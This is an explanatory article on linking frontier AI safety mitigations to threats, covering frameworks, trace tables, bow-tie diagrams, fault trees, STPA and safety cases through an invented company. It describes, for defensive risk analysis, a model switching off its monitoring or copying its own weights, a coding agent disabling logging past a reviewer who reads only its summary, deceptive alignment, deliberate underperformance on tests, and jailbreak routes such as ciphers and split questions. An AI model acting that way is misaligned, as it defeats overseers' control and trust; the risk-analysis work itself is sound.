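# Tracing AI safety mitigations to the threats they are meant to stop

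## What it means to trace a mitigation to a threat

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish documents about how they keep those models from causing serious harm. These documents list many protective measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what it writes, checking who opens an account and guarding the files that make up the model. Each of these is a mitigation, which is any measure that should make a harm less likely or less severe. Technical mitigations that apply to the model or to access to it, such as refusal training, are also called safeguards.

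A long list of mitigations can give little idea what each one is for. For example, filtering a chatbot's answers does nothing to stop a thief from copying the model and running it elsewhere. For each mitigation, a reader needs to know which threat it is meant to stop and what evidence shows that it does. A trace is a record that links a threat to a mitigation, and the mitigation to evidence that it works against that threat.

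The lists also mix measures already in place with commitments, which are published promises by a company to apply a mitigation or follow a procedure. Whether a sentence contains a commitment depends on small words such as "will" and "might". Magic, a company that builds coding models, did not firmly commit to refusal training when it wrote that it "will train" its models to refuse harmful requests, because the sentence belongs to a list of examples of mitigations that it "might employ". The policy text appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

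### Frameworks, cards and principles

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must add stronger mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company adds safeguards, then judges whether they lower the risk enough for release.

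A system card, which developed from the shorter model card, reports the tests, risks and safeguards of a single model. The developer publishes it with the model. Auditors, regulators and businesses that build on the model can use this documentation to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. It does not reduce risk directly, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

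Principles documents are more general. Companies, governments and international bodies write them to state values that AI should respect, such as safety or fairness. Some developers also publish a model specification, which sets out the principles their own model should follow. Statements of values tend to contain fewer named threats and test results than system cards, though companies often present both as evidence of responsible conduct.

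The first frameworks date from 2023. In July of that year, many leading companies committed to safety practices including red-teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. The research organisation METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy, Anthropic published the first one in September, and OpenAI followed with a beta version of its own. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a similar idea, "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific mitigations at each. In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted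 twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025, while METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Since then the law has given companies a stronger reason to write frameworks. *California SB 53* (2025), enacted in September 2025, carries civil penalties for violations. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. In Europe, companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown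 University, describes the Code as voluntary. Five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework from 2026 alone, so any statement about what a framework contains needs a date.

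### The five links

A full trace has five links:

1. the threat
2. the step towards harm that the mitigation interrupts
3. the mitigation
4. the evidence that it interrupts that step
5. the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has applied its mitigations

Acme, an invented company, runs a chatbot on its own servers and lets its staff use the same model as a coding agent. It worries about three threats. An outsider could misuse the hosted model (T1). An outsider could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it (T2). Or the model could act against Acme, for instance by switching off the software that monitors it (T3). Acme has four mitigations: a classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers, identity checks on accounts, security around the weights, and a training course for staff.

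To trace the classifier, Acme starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. METR defines threat models as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. The European Commission's Code uses the term "risk modelling" for nearly the same idea, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. People often use "threat model" for just a subject heading such as "cyber", which leaves out the attacker and the steps. The Frontier Model Forum expects a more detailed scenario that covers the tasks the attacker must complete, the model abilities that would help, and the other tools involved.

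Acme's threat model for misuse could describe a person with some training in chemistry who opens an account, asks for a way to make a toxic agent, receives a usable answer, buys the ingredients, makes the agent and releases it. That sequence is one pathway, and the threat model might include others, such as one in which a person splits the question into twenty innocent-looking parts. On the first pathway, the classifier interrupts the step at which the person receives a usable answer, but it has no effect on the purchase of ingredients.

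Once Acme has named the step, it knows what to test. A red team can test whether people with some chemistry training can get a usable answer past the classifier, while it is hard to measure whether the classifier "improves safety." Acme also has to describe the mitigation exactly enough to match it to the test. If the classifier covers the website but not the interface that business customers use, a test on the website will miss the unprotected route.

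Residual risk is the link that people most easily misjudge. Suppose the red team finds that the classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous requests. If an attacker keeps rephrasing the request and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If Acme closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with one account gets three attempts and the chance falls to about 14 percent. An attacker who can open seven accounts gets 21 attempts, which raises it to about 66 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, so the true figure could be higher. The risk that the classifier leaves therefore depends heavily on the account checks. These figures cover only the chance of getting an answer, and the attacker would still have to make the weapon.

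Official texts already contain much of this chain. Under the UK government's Seoul text, signatories consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations" and go ahead only if they judge that "residual risks" stay below their thresholds. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is closer to the full chain. Under its procedure, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which threat actors, describes the safeguards, documents evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether all of that is sufficient. The procedure covers only misuse and leaves out security against model theft, so it would help Acme with one of its three threats.

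### Acme's table

A year later Acme releases a second, more capable model, and its system card lists the same four mitigations. The simplest way to check the card is to put the threats in rows and the mitigations in columns, and to enter only the connections and the evidence that Acme has written down. (Bow-tie diagrams draw such connections as lines, and safety cases argue for them at length.)

| Threat | Classifier | Account checks | Weight security | Staff training |
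|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: an outsider misuses the hosted model | Blocks dangerous answers. Evidence: red-team test of the first model | Keep banned users out. Evidence: a fall in payment fraud | – | – |
| T2: an outsider steals the weights | – | – | Keeps the weights on Acme's servers. Evidence: none given | – |
| T3: the model acts against Acme | – | – | – | – |

Most of the blanks are harmless, since nobody expects a classifier to prevent theft. But the rows depend on one another. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifier or account checks, so weak security in the theft row undoes the mitigations in the misuse row.

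#### A mitigation with no threat

The staff training column is empty because Acme's card states only that all staff complete annual training in responsible AI. The course may well be useful, and it would bear on theft if it taught employees to recognise fake login pages. But unless the training is tied to a threat, nobody at Acme can tell whether it works or whether to drop it when money is short, and it makes the list of protections look longer. The Seoul text has a similar commitment in the same paragraph as red-teaming and insider threats. Signatories promise to develop AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", which may be a fine aim but stops no particular harm. An untraced measure that restricts customers can also constrain legitimate use, which Ziosi and colleagues call over-enforcement.

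#### A threat with no mitigation

Nothing prevents the model from acting against Acme, and improving the classifier will not change that. The consequence of this gap is the harm itself. Rows like this one are easy to leave empty because the methods are new. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described risks from autonomous AI behaviour as entirely novel and without established ways to assess them.

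A worse version of the fault is to leave a threat out of the table, so that the gap doesn't show. In METR's comparison from December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The European Commission's Code fixes some of the rows in advance by requiring every signatory to consider loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

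#### A connection with no evidence

Acme lists weight security as a mitigation for theft but reports no test of it. The security could still be excellent, and Acme could have a good reason to withhold details, since they might help a thief. California's law permits redactions that protect a developer's cybersecurity, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If a card omits the subject entirely, readers can't tell whether the developer tested its security and withheld the results or never tested it.

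Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence that frontier AI controls work as "severely limited", partly because many of the controls are so new. They warn that fragile mitigations create unjustified confidence, so companies may rely on protection they do not have when they release models. Expert opinion can fill some of the gap in evidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked specialists to judge how well a range of measures would work against four categories of risk, in effect filling in a table like Acme's with informed guesses. Acme can reasonably use such judgments to decide what to test first, but not to establish whether its own weights are safe.

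#### Evidence for a different threat or an older model

Both filled cells in the misuse row have this fault, which is harder to spot than a blank cell because the evidence is real. Payment fraud did fall after Acme introduced account checks. But the calculation above depended on how many new accounts a banned person can open. The fraud figures don't measure that, and they leave out any attacker who pays with a valid card.

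Acme could easily make the same mistake in the empty T3 row by listing weight security and citing tests against outside attackers. Weight security is relevant there because a model might try to copy its own weights to another server, and the European Commission's Code counts a model's escape with its own weights among insider threats. But the Code's standard outside attacker resembles a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and no existing access to the company, whereas Acme's coding agent starts with access. A security test against that team would provide little evidence about whether weight security would stop the agent.

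The red team tested the classifier on the first model. The second model is more capable and may give dangerous help in forms that the classifier does not recognise. Attackers have also had a year to find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for this reason. Ziosi and colleagues write that without it, warning signals become outdated as models and users change, and trigger the wrong responses.

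The European Commission's Code lets a company rely on an earlier model's assessment if it can justify treating the new model as similarly safe or safer. Acme would struggle to do this for a model it advertises as more capable. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Acme could have listed the release of a stronger model as one of those conditions when it published the first card.

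## Trace tables and bow-tie diagrams

Two other industries require companies to write down how their protections connect to dangers. Evaluators check secure computer products, such as electronic passports and payment terminals, against the Common Criteria, an international standard. Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, a standard for risk management. Acme could borrow rules from both standards for its table, though neither set would catch every fault in the table.

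### Two standards that require a trace

Under Common Criteria (2022), a developer starts with a list of threats. Each threat consists of an attacker, an asset and a harmful action, for example a paid, skilled hacker copying confidential files from a company's network. The developer then writes security objectives, short statements of what the product or its surroundings must achieve. Every item in the description of the security problem must have at least one objective, and every objective must trace to at least one item, or it is "spurious".

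The developer must also justify the trace by arguing that achieving the objectives would counter the threat. In the standard's example, an attacker reads confidential information on its way from A to B, and the objective is to keep everything sent between A and B confidential. One line of argument is enough for that threat. A threat that needs several objectives takes more work because the developer has to show that together they are sufficient.

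The rule against spurious objectives does not require every objective to trace to a threat. The security problem also includes an organisation's policies and assumptions, and an objective can trace to any of these. Acme's staff training, for example, has no threat attached to it. If Acme adopted a policy that all staff complete annual training, the course could be traced to that policy even though nobody had said what it protects against.

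"Countering" a threat is also weaker than it sounds, since it can mean making an attack less likely to succeed, requiring more expertise from the attacker, or insuring the asset, though insurance would do little for the victims of a chemical attack.

The standard treats the threat list as "axiomatic", so evaluators do not assess it, and a developer that left T3 off the list could still produce a complete trace. The standard does warn that the results depend heavily on the list's quality. Evaluators also accept assumptions about the product's surroundings without testing them, and these assumptions would probably cover much of Acme's protection, including its staff and buildings. The final draft of the next edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) keeps the clauses on tracing and on countering threats.

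ISO 14971 covers hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as radiation from a scanner, and need no attacker. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in 2025. British and American regulators both accept the standard as the main guide to managing device risks, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*.

The manufacturer keeps a file that traces each identified hazard to four things:

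- the analysis of the risk
- the decision on whether the risk needs reducing
- the controls, with verification
- the evaluation of the residual risk

Van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the reason for this rule is completeness. The trace should show that the manufacturer has dealt with every hazard and adequately controlled every risk.

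The 2007 edition, reprinted in Department of Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 14971:2009* (2009), separately requires the manufacturer to verify that a control is in place and to verify that it works. Acme would first confirm that its classifier runs on every route to the model, and then test whether it stops dangerous answers. The 2007 edition also requires a review of any new hazards that a control creates. Acme's identity checks would create one if the company stored passport scans, since those are worth stealing.

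The ISO trace runs one way, starting from hazards, so a control with no hazard, such as Acme's staff training, could stay in the file for years without showing up as a gap. Greenlight Guru's *What are the Risk Management Documentation Requirements of ISO 14971?* (2022) quotes an annex in which "traceability" means only that the manufacturer can locate all the relevant records. A full set of records shows that the manufacturer went through the process for each hazard. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for whether the remaining risk is low enough, because the standard specifies no acceptable level.

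The paperwork grows quickly. In *Risk Management File vs Risk Management Report*, Chen (2026) gives an example with 125 items to trace: five hazards each lead to five hazardous situations, each with five possible harms. Chen, a consultant, also says auditors cite missing traceability more often than any other deficiency. Acme has only three threats, so it could combine the two standards without too much paperwork by tracing in both directions and adding columns for verification and residual risk.

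### Drawing a bow-tie for T1

Even a good trace table hides something. Acme's table connects the classifier to T1, but T1 contains several pathways, and the classifier may work on only some of them. A bow-tie diagram gives each pathway its own line. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe the steps in a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. For T1, Acme would do the following:

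1. Write the dangerous event in the middle. Here it is "an outsider receives usable instructions for a toxic agent", which is specific enough for Acme to tell whether it has happened.
2. List the causes on the left. One person gets the instructions with a jailbreak, another splits the question into twenty innocent-looking parts, and a banned user comes back through a stolen account.
3. Put preventive barriers on the line between each cause and the event. Acme's classifier counts as two barriers, because one filter reads requests and another reads answers.
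4. List the consequences on the right. The person could make and release the agent, or post the jailbreak online for others to use.
5. Put barriers on those lines too, for measures that limit the damage after the event.
6. Note what could make each barrier fail, and what guards against that. A newly published jailbreak could weaken both filters, so Acme might search online forums for new ones every week.
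7. Underneath, list the activities that keep the barriers working, such as audits, maintenance and training.

Simple bow-ties stop after the fifth step. Written out as a table, Acme's would look like this:

| Line | Barriers on it |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak → usable instructions | Request filter, answer filter, account checks |
| Twenty innocent-looking questions → usable instructions | Account checks |
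| Stolen account → usable instructions | Request filter, answer filter |
| Usable instructions → release of the agent | Chemical suppliers' checks on buyers |
| Usable instructions → jailbreak posted online | Weekly search of forums, retraining of the filters |

The line with twenty questions is poorly guarded. Both filters read one message at a time, so each harmless question passes. The account checks remain, but they do little against a first-time user with a genuine passport. In the trace table, a single filled cell covered both this line and the well-guarded jailbreak line. Acme now has a reason to build a safeguard it lacks, such as a monitor that reads a whole conversation or an account's full history.

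The right side has few barriers for a different reason. Acme can close the person's account after the event, but the person keeps the instructions. Chemical suppliers control the only barrier before release, so Acme shouldn't take much credit for it.

Koessler and Schuett sketch two bow-ties for AI companies. In the first, the dangerous event is a model copying itself during or just after training. Preventive barriers include keeping the training computers off outside networks and requiring several people to approve access, and later barriers include automated searches for copies. The second covers users who get around limits on how much they can use a model, for example by opening many accounts. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies try the method because it is simple, but note that it treats each line as a straight chain and leaves out interactions between barriers. They also warn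 that some diagrams need protection from attackers, so a company might publish the lines and barriers but withhold what makes each barrier fail.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes a study in which people who build AI agents filled in a bow-tie diagram for a risk in their own products and were asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each preventive control. Participants chose risks they had already tried to mitigate. This suits a study of how developers choose controls, but it can't uncover a threat with no mitigation, like Acme's T3.

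### Fault trees and STPA

A fault tree also starts from one dangerous event and works backwards to its causes, but it joins them with the logical operators AND and OR. On the jailbreak line, the event happens only if the request filter fails AND the answer filter fails AND the account checks fail. An OR then joins this line to the other two. An analyst can use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. For a person who splits the question into twenty parts, the minimal cut set contains only the failure of the account checks.

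The tree can also show a shared cause, a single fault that disables several barriers together. Suppose Acme trained both filters on the same examples, and a jailbreak written in an obscure cipher gets past both. The analyst draws this fault once and connects it to both filters. The cipher and a failure of the account checks now form a new cut set, so two failures are enough. An ordinary bow-tie seems to require three because it shows the filters as two bars on a line, which readers tend to count as two protections.

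*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bow-tie as a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right. An event tree starts from an event and branches on whether each later protection works. Acme could therefore draw the bow-tie first and add the trees' logic only where barriers might fail together.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a different idea of how accidents happen, which is that interactions between parts can cause harm even if no part has broken. Its inventors designed it for complex systems that contain a lot of software. The analyst defines the losses to avoid, then draws who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The central step is listing unsafe control actions, in which a controller fails to act, acts in the wrong situation, acts too early or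 too late, or continues for too long or stops too soon.

Koessler and Schuett take an example from aviation, in which the automatic brakes do too little and the flight crew does not brake by hand. The analyst then looks for possible causes, such as misleading signals from the wheel sensors. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the release of a language model. In their example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure, and the human override comes late.

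STPA would help Acme most with T3. Suppose Acme's coding agent proposes a change that fixes a bug and also switches off some logging, and an engineer approves it after reading only the agent's own summary. A bow-tie would show "human review" as a barrier, and the review did take place. STPA would list the approval as an unsafe control action and lead the analyst to its cause: the engineer's information came from the system under review. Acme could fix this by giving the engineer an independent list of changed files.

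STPA takes much more effort than a bow-tie, and the claim that it finds more causes than other techniques comes from its inventors. Koessler and Schuett "recommend" bow-ties and only "encourage" STPA. That ranking seems right for T1, where the pathways are fairly linear, but wrong for a model that can influence the people and tools that supervise it.

### Multiplying the barriers

Barriers on the same line invite multiplication. Suppose 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt along the jailbreak line, and count each person's whole campaign as one attempt, however often they rephrase. The request filter fails with probability 0.1, the answer filter with probability 0.2 and the account checks with probability 0.05. All of these figures are invented. If the barriers fail independently, the expected number of successes is

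1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 a year.

If the shared cause disables both filters at once in 5 percent of attempts, those 50 attempts face only the account checks, and 2.5 of them succeed. The other 950 face all three barriers, and 0.95 succeed. The total is 3.45, more than three times the first answer.

Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this. With the shared cause included, the request filter fails in 14.5 percent of attempts and the answer filter in 24 percent. Acme could measure both rates perfectly, multiply them together and by 0.05, and get 1.74 successes per 1,000 attempts, about half the true figure. To find the missing successes, it would have to run the same attacks against both filters and count how often both fail on the same attack.

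The shared cause also changes which improvement is worth making. If the barriers are independent, halving the request filter's failure rate halves the number of successes. With the shared cause, the same improvement lowers the number only from 3.45 to about 2.98, because a better request filter doesn't stop the 50 attempts that the shared cause lets past both filters. Halving the failure rate of the account checks would lower the total to about 1.73.

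T2 has to be calculated separately because the two filters and the account checks do not prevent theft of the weights. If thieves make 10 attempts a year and a single security barrier fails with probability 0.02, the expected number of thefts is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If Acme halved the failure rates of both filters and the account checks, successful misuse would fall from 1 to 0.125 a year in the independent case, but the expected number of thefts would still be 0.2 a year.

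Adding the two results to get 1.2 incidents a year would be a mistake, because a theft and a dangerous answer are different harms. If each unfiltered stolen copy gave 50 people usable instructions, T2 would lead to an average of 10 such cases a year, ten times as many as the jailbreak line produces with independent barriers.

### Published models for AI

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind with real experts and data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by criticizing the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks for not measuring the actual risk. Aviation rules, by contrast, limit the risk directly. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

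Their model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Acme's 1,000 attempts might come from 200 people who try five times each. Splitting the number up shows where different mitigations act. Prosecutions might reduce the number of attackers, account bans might reduce the number of attempts each makes, and filters might reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

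Murray and colleagues first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how it would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The experts give ranges, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. This produces a spread of possible outcomes, which a company could use to state the chance that annual damage exceeds a certain sum. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the approach to cyberattacks and compares estimates from human experts with estimates from language models.

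Both papers estimate uplift, meaning how much AI adds to the risk. To estimate a mitigation's effect, a company would have to run such a model with and without the mitigation, and would need evidence for how the inputs differ. Murray and colleagues point to one framework that comes closer, by Barrett and colleagues. It combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards on a developer's interface work into a single risk estimate within a safety case.

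Numbers are hardest to justify for loss of control. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram whose central event is that a human "loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Its causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The preventive barriers include limits on computing power, red-teaming and tools for examining a model's inner workings. The central event is vague. People could disagree for months about whether control had been lost, whereas a company can look for a model copying itself. Red-teaming is also an odd barrier, because finding a fault helps only if somebody acts on it.

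A simulation can make the estimates in such a diagram look more certain than they are. Suppose an analyst names six causes and thinks each adds between 0 and 4 percentage points to the probability of losing control, with every value equally likely. If the computer draws the six values separately, high guesses offset low ones, and 90 percent of the totals fall between about 7 and 17 percent. But the errors may not offset each other, because the same experts probably supplied all six guesses and the same barrier may guard several lines. If one mistaken belief pushes all six values up or down together, the range widens to between about 1 and 23 percent.

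### Objections

Ziosi and colleagues warn that frontier AI can strain methods engineers first developed for bounded, predictable systems. In a bounded system, the number of attempts and the failure rates stay roughly constant. Attackers change both as they learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues warn that calculations that ignore this will understate the risk.

Suppose that halfway through the year in Acme's calculation, someone publishes a jailbreak that always defeats the request filter. If we ignore the shared cause, the first 500 attempts produce 0.5 successes and the other 500 produce 5, so the yearly total rises from 1 to 5.5. If Acme repairs the filter within a week, the total is only about 1.2. A fixed failure rate becomes inaccurate when attackers adapt, but a model that includes time can account for some of that adaptation. In this model, the speed of repair matters more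 than the filter's original score, so Acme should test how fast it can respond and put the result on the diagram.

Attackers can also change routes. If better filters drive some of them to theft, attempts in T2 rise even though the security barrier is as good as before. A trace table can't predict how many attackers will switch, but it does show which barriers they would face on the other route.

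A more basic complaint is that the failure rates are guesses. If each of Acme's three rates could be half or double the stated value, the calculation that treats failures as independent gives anything from 0.125 to 8 successes a year. T1 could then produce fewer incidents than T2 or 40 times as many. Structured ways of questioning experts help somewhat. One is the Delphi technique, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur over 30 years. That study covered the American mental health profession, though, and unprecedented events are harder to forecast. Touzet and colleagues add that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

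This objection is right about totals, and Acme would be unwise to publish "3.45 successes a year" as a fact. But some conclusions hold even if the inputs are wrong. The filters do nothing to stop weight theft, whatever their failure rates. The calculation also shows which guess Acme most needs to replace with a measurement. Of the 3.45 successes, 2.5 come from the shared cause, so a joint test of the two filters would be more useful than another round of separate tests.

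Some protections don't need a failure rate. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable in that field. Acme could require that no single employee be able to download the weights, and an auditor could check that directly. Touzet and colleagues doubt that fixed requirements can yet cover a model's own behaviour, because developers can't fully explain why a model does what it does. Fixed requirements would therefore help with T2 well before they help with T3.

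The strongest objection to a strict trace concerns general measures. A good safety culture, in which staff report problems early and managers listen, may help against every threat on the list, but a table that requires one threat for each mitigation would undervalue it. Suppose early reporting cuts the share of attempts made while two filters are disabled from 5 percent to 2 percent. Successful misuse would fall from 3.45 to 1.98 cases a year, a larger gain than from halving the request filter's failure rate. Early reporting might also expose a careless administrator before a thief exploits the carelessness, or an engineer who approves the coding agent's changes without reading them.

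Bow-tie diagrams already have a place for general measures. In the fuller version that Koessler and Schuett describe, training, audits and inspections sit underneath the diagram because they maintain the barriers above. Acme can therefore trace a general measure to the barriers it supports, and through them to several threats. It would have to name those barriers and say what should change if the measure works, such as the time between a filter breaking and somebody reporting it.

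Threats that nobody has thought of still have no row, so a measure that helps against them can't trace to one. Such measures include staff who feel free to raise odd observations, a tested way to take a model offline and some spare money for emergencies. A company that cut every untraced measure would cut these early. It is better to list them separately and judge them by drills. Acme could have an employee report an invented fault one night, without warning the managers, and time how long the company takes to switch the model off. Its annual course in responsible AI would need a comparable test.

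## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Acme's bow-tie diagram shows where each barrier sits, and a safety case would argue that the barriers together make the model safe enough to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed fixed design rules, and critics argued that these rules did not push them to examine the dangers of their own systems.

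### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the conditions a system must meet to count as safe enough. In their sketch for an AI model, the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million a year. An objective must concern an outcome. "We tested our chatbot with the best available methods" would not be a valid objective for Acme, because the chatbot could still be dangerous after those tests.

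The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for suspicious activity and alerts staff. The case also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once real improvements use up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case, a condition that Acme's card did not include.

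The evidence includes test results, red-team reports and expert opinion, along with an account of how the developer obtained them. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The developer bears the burden of proof because a reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

A safety case goes further than a report on whether a company followed its own frontier safety framework. Acme could show that its model stays under every capability threshold in the framework, but it would also have to explain why a model under those thresholds is safe enough.

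The top claim in a case is too broad to test, so the developer keeps splitting it until each piece is something a person could check. For T1, the misuse threat, Acme might begin like this:

- Releasing the second model does not raise the risk of a chemical attack above Acme's limit.
  - A customer with some chemistry training would need months to get usable instructions past the safeguards.
    - The safeguards run on every route to the model. (Check: inspect the website and the business interface.)
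    - Skilled testers take months to get past them. (Check: run a red-team test on the second model.)
  - Few people who want to carry out such an attack would keep trying for months. (Check: ask specialists who study past attackers.)
  - If somebody publishes a faster method, Acme repairs the safeguards before anyone can use it to finish a weapon. (Check: hold a timed drill.)

All the lower claims could be true and the top one still false, for instance if a thief copied the weights and sold them to a chemist. Acme must also claim that no other route matters, which no single test can establish. Its trace table helps a little, because anyone who reads it will at least notice T2.

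### Lacking an ability, or containing it

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to use it that way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer first describes how a model could help an attacker. It then picks proxy tasks, which are smaller exercises the model should be able to do if it could give that help, and decides how to run them. If the model does badly, the developer argues that it could not help with a real attack.

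Each of these steps can go wrong. The exercises may require different skills from a real attack, better prompting might have raised the scores, and a model might do badly on purpose. Feakins and colleagues also find a structural flaw in the template. It goes straight from the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. A low score on some hacking exercises is weak evidence about novel attacks without an explanation of why a model that could invent one would have scored higher.

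In a safeguard argument, a developer accepts that its model could help with something dangerous but argues that safeguards keep the risk low. Developers need this argument once their tests show that a model gives real help with such tasks. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), some developers were close to that point by May 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were nearing its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards for its newest model.

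The difference matters most when somebody steals the weights. If Acme's inability argument is right, the stolen model can't help much with weapons, at least until the thief trains it further. If Acme relies on a safeguard argument, the thief gets a dangerous model without the classifier. A company that switches from an inability argument to a safeguard argument therefore needs better security from the day it switches, even if the thieves haven't changed.

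Neither argument gives much assurance against T3, in which a capable model acts against Acme. Buhl and colleagues mention a third argument for very capable systems, that the model would not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. They add that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about such systems.

### A worked safeguard case

Clymer and colleagues trace an imaginary developer's safety case from threat to conclusion. The attacker is a "novice", a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through one particular pathway, labelled Y.

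The developer's safeguards resemble Acme's but go further. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters both requests and answers, checks identities, bans suspicious users and reports the worst offenders to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains both the model and the filters against known jailbreaks.

#### Measuring the effort

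Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each tester spends. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given time.

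Bans would constantly interrupt the red team's testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. It leaves the testers' accounts open, but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and set up new accounts. If a new account takes three days to set up, a tester who would have lost four accounts has 12 days added to their score.

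#### Turning effort into risk

The developer converts the curves into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The yearly risk in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is just the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer works out R with the protected model available and again with no model at all, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the case with no model contains the success curve for the unprotected model. This must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

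The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs a month with the unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes two months longer, the novice reaches that chance after three months, by which time some people will have given up.

Suppose Acme expects 100 attempts a year, and for every month of useful work with the model, an attacker has to spend two more months evading safeguards. The figures here are invented.

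| Time a person will spend | Attempts a year | Success with no model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 20% | 5% |

With no model, Acme expects 0.1 successes a year. The unprotected model raises that to 3.8 and the protected one to 0.8, so the uplift from the protected model is 0.7. If Acme's threshold is one extra success a year, it can release the protected model. Acme could multiply these figures by D to express them as deaths or money.

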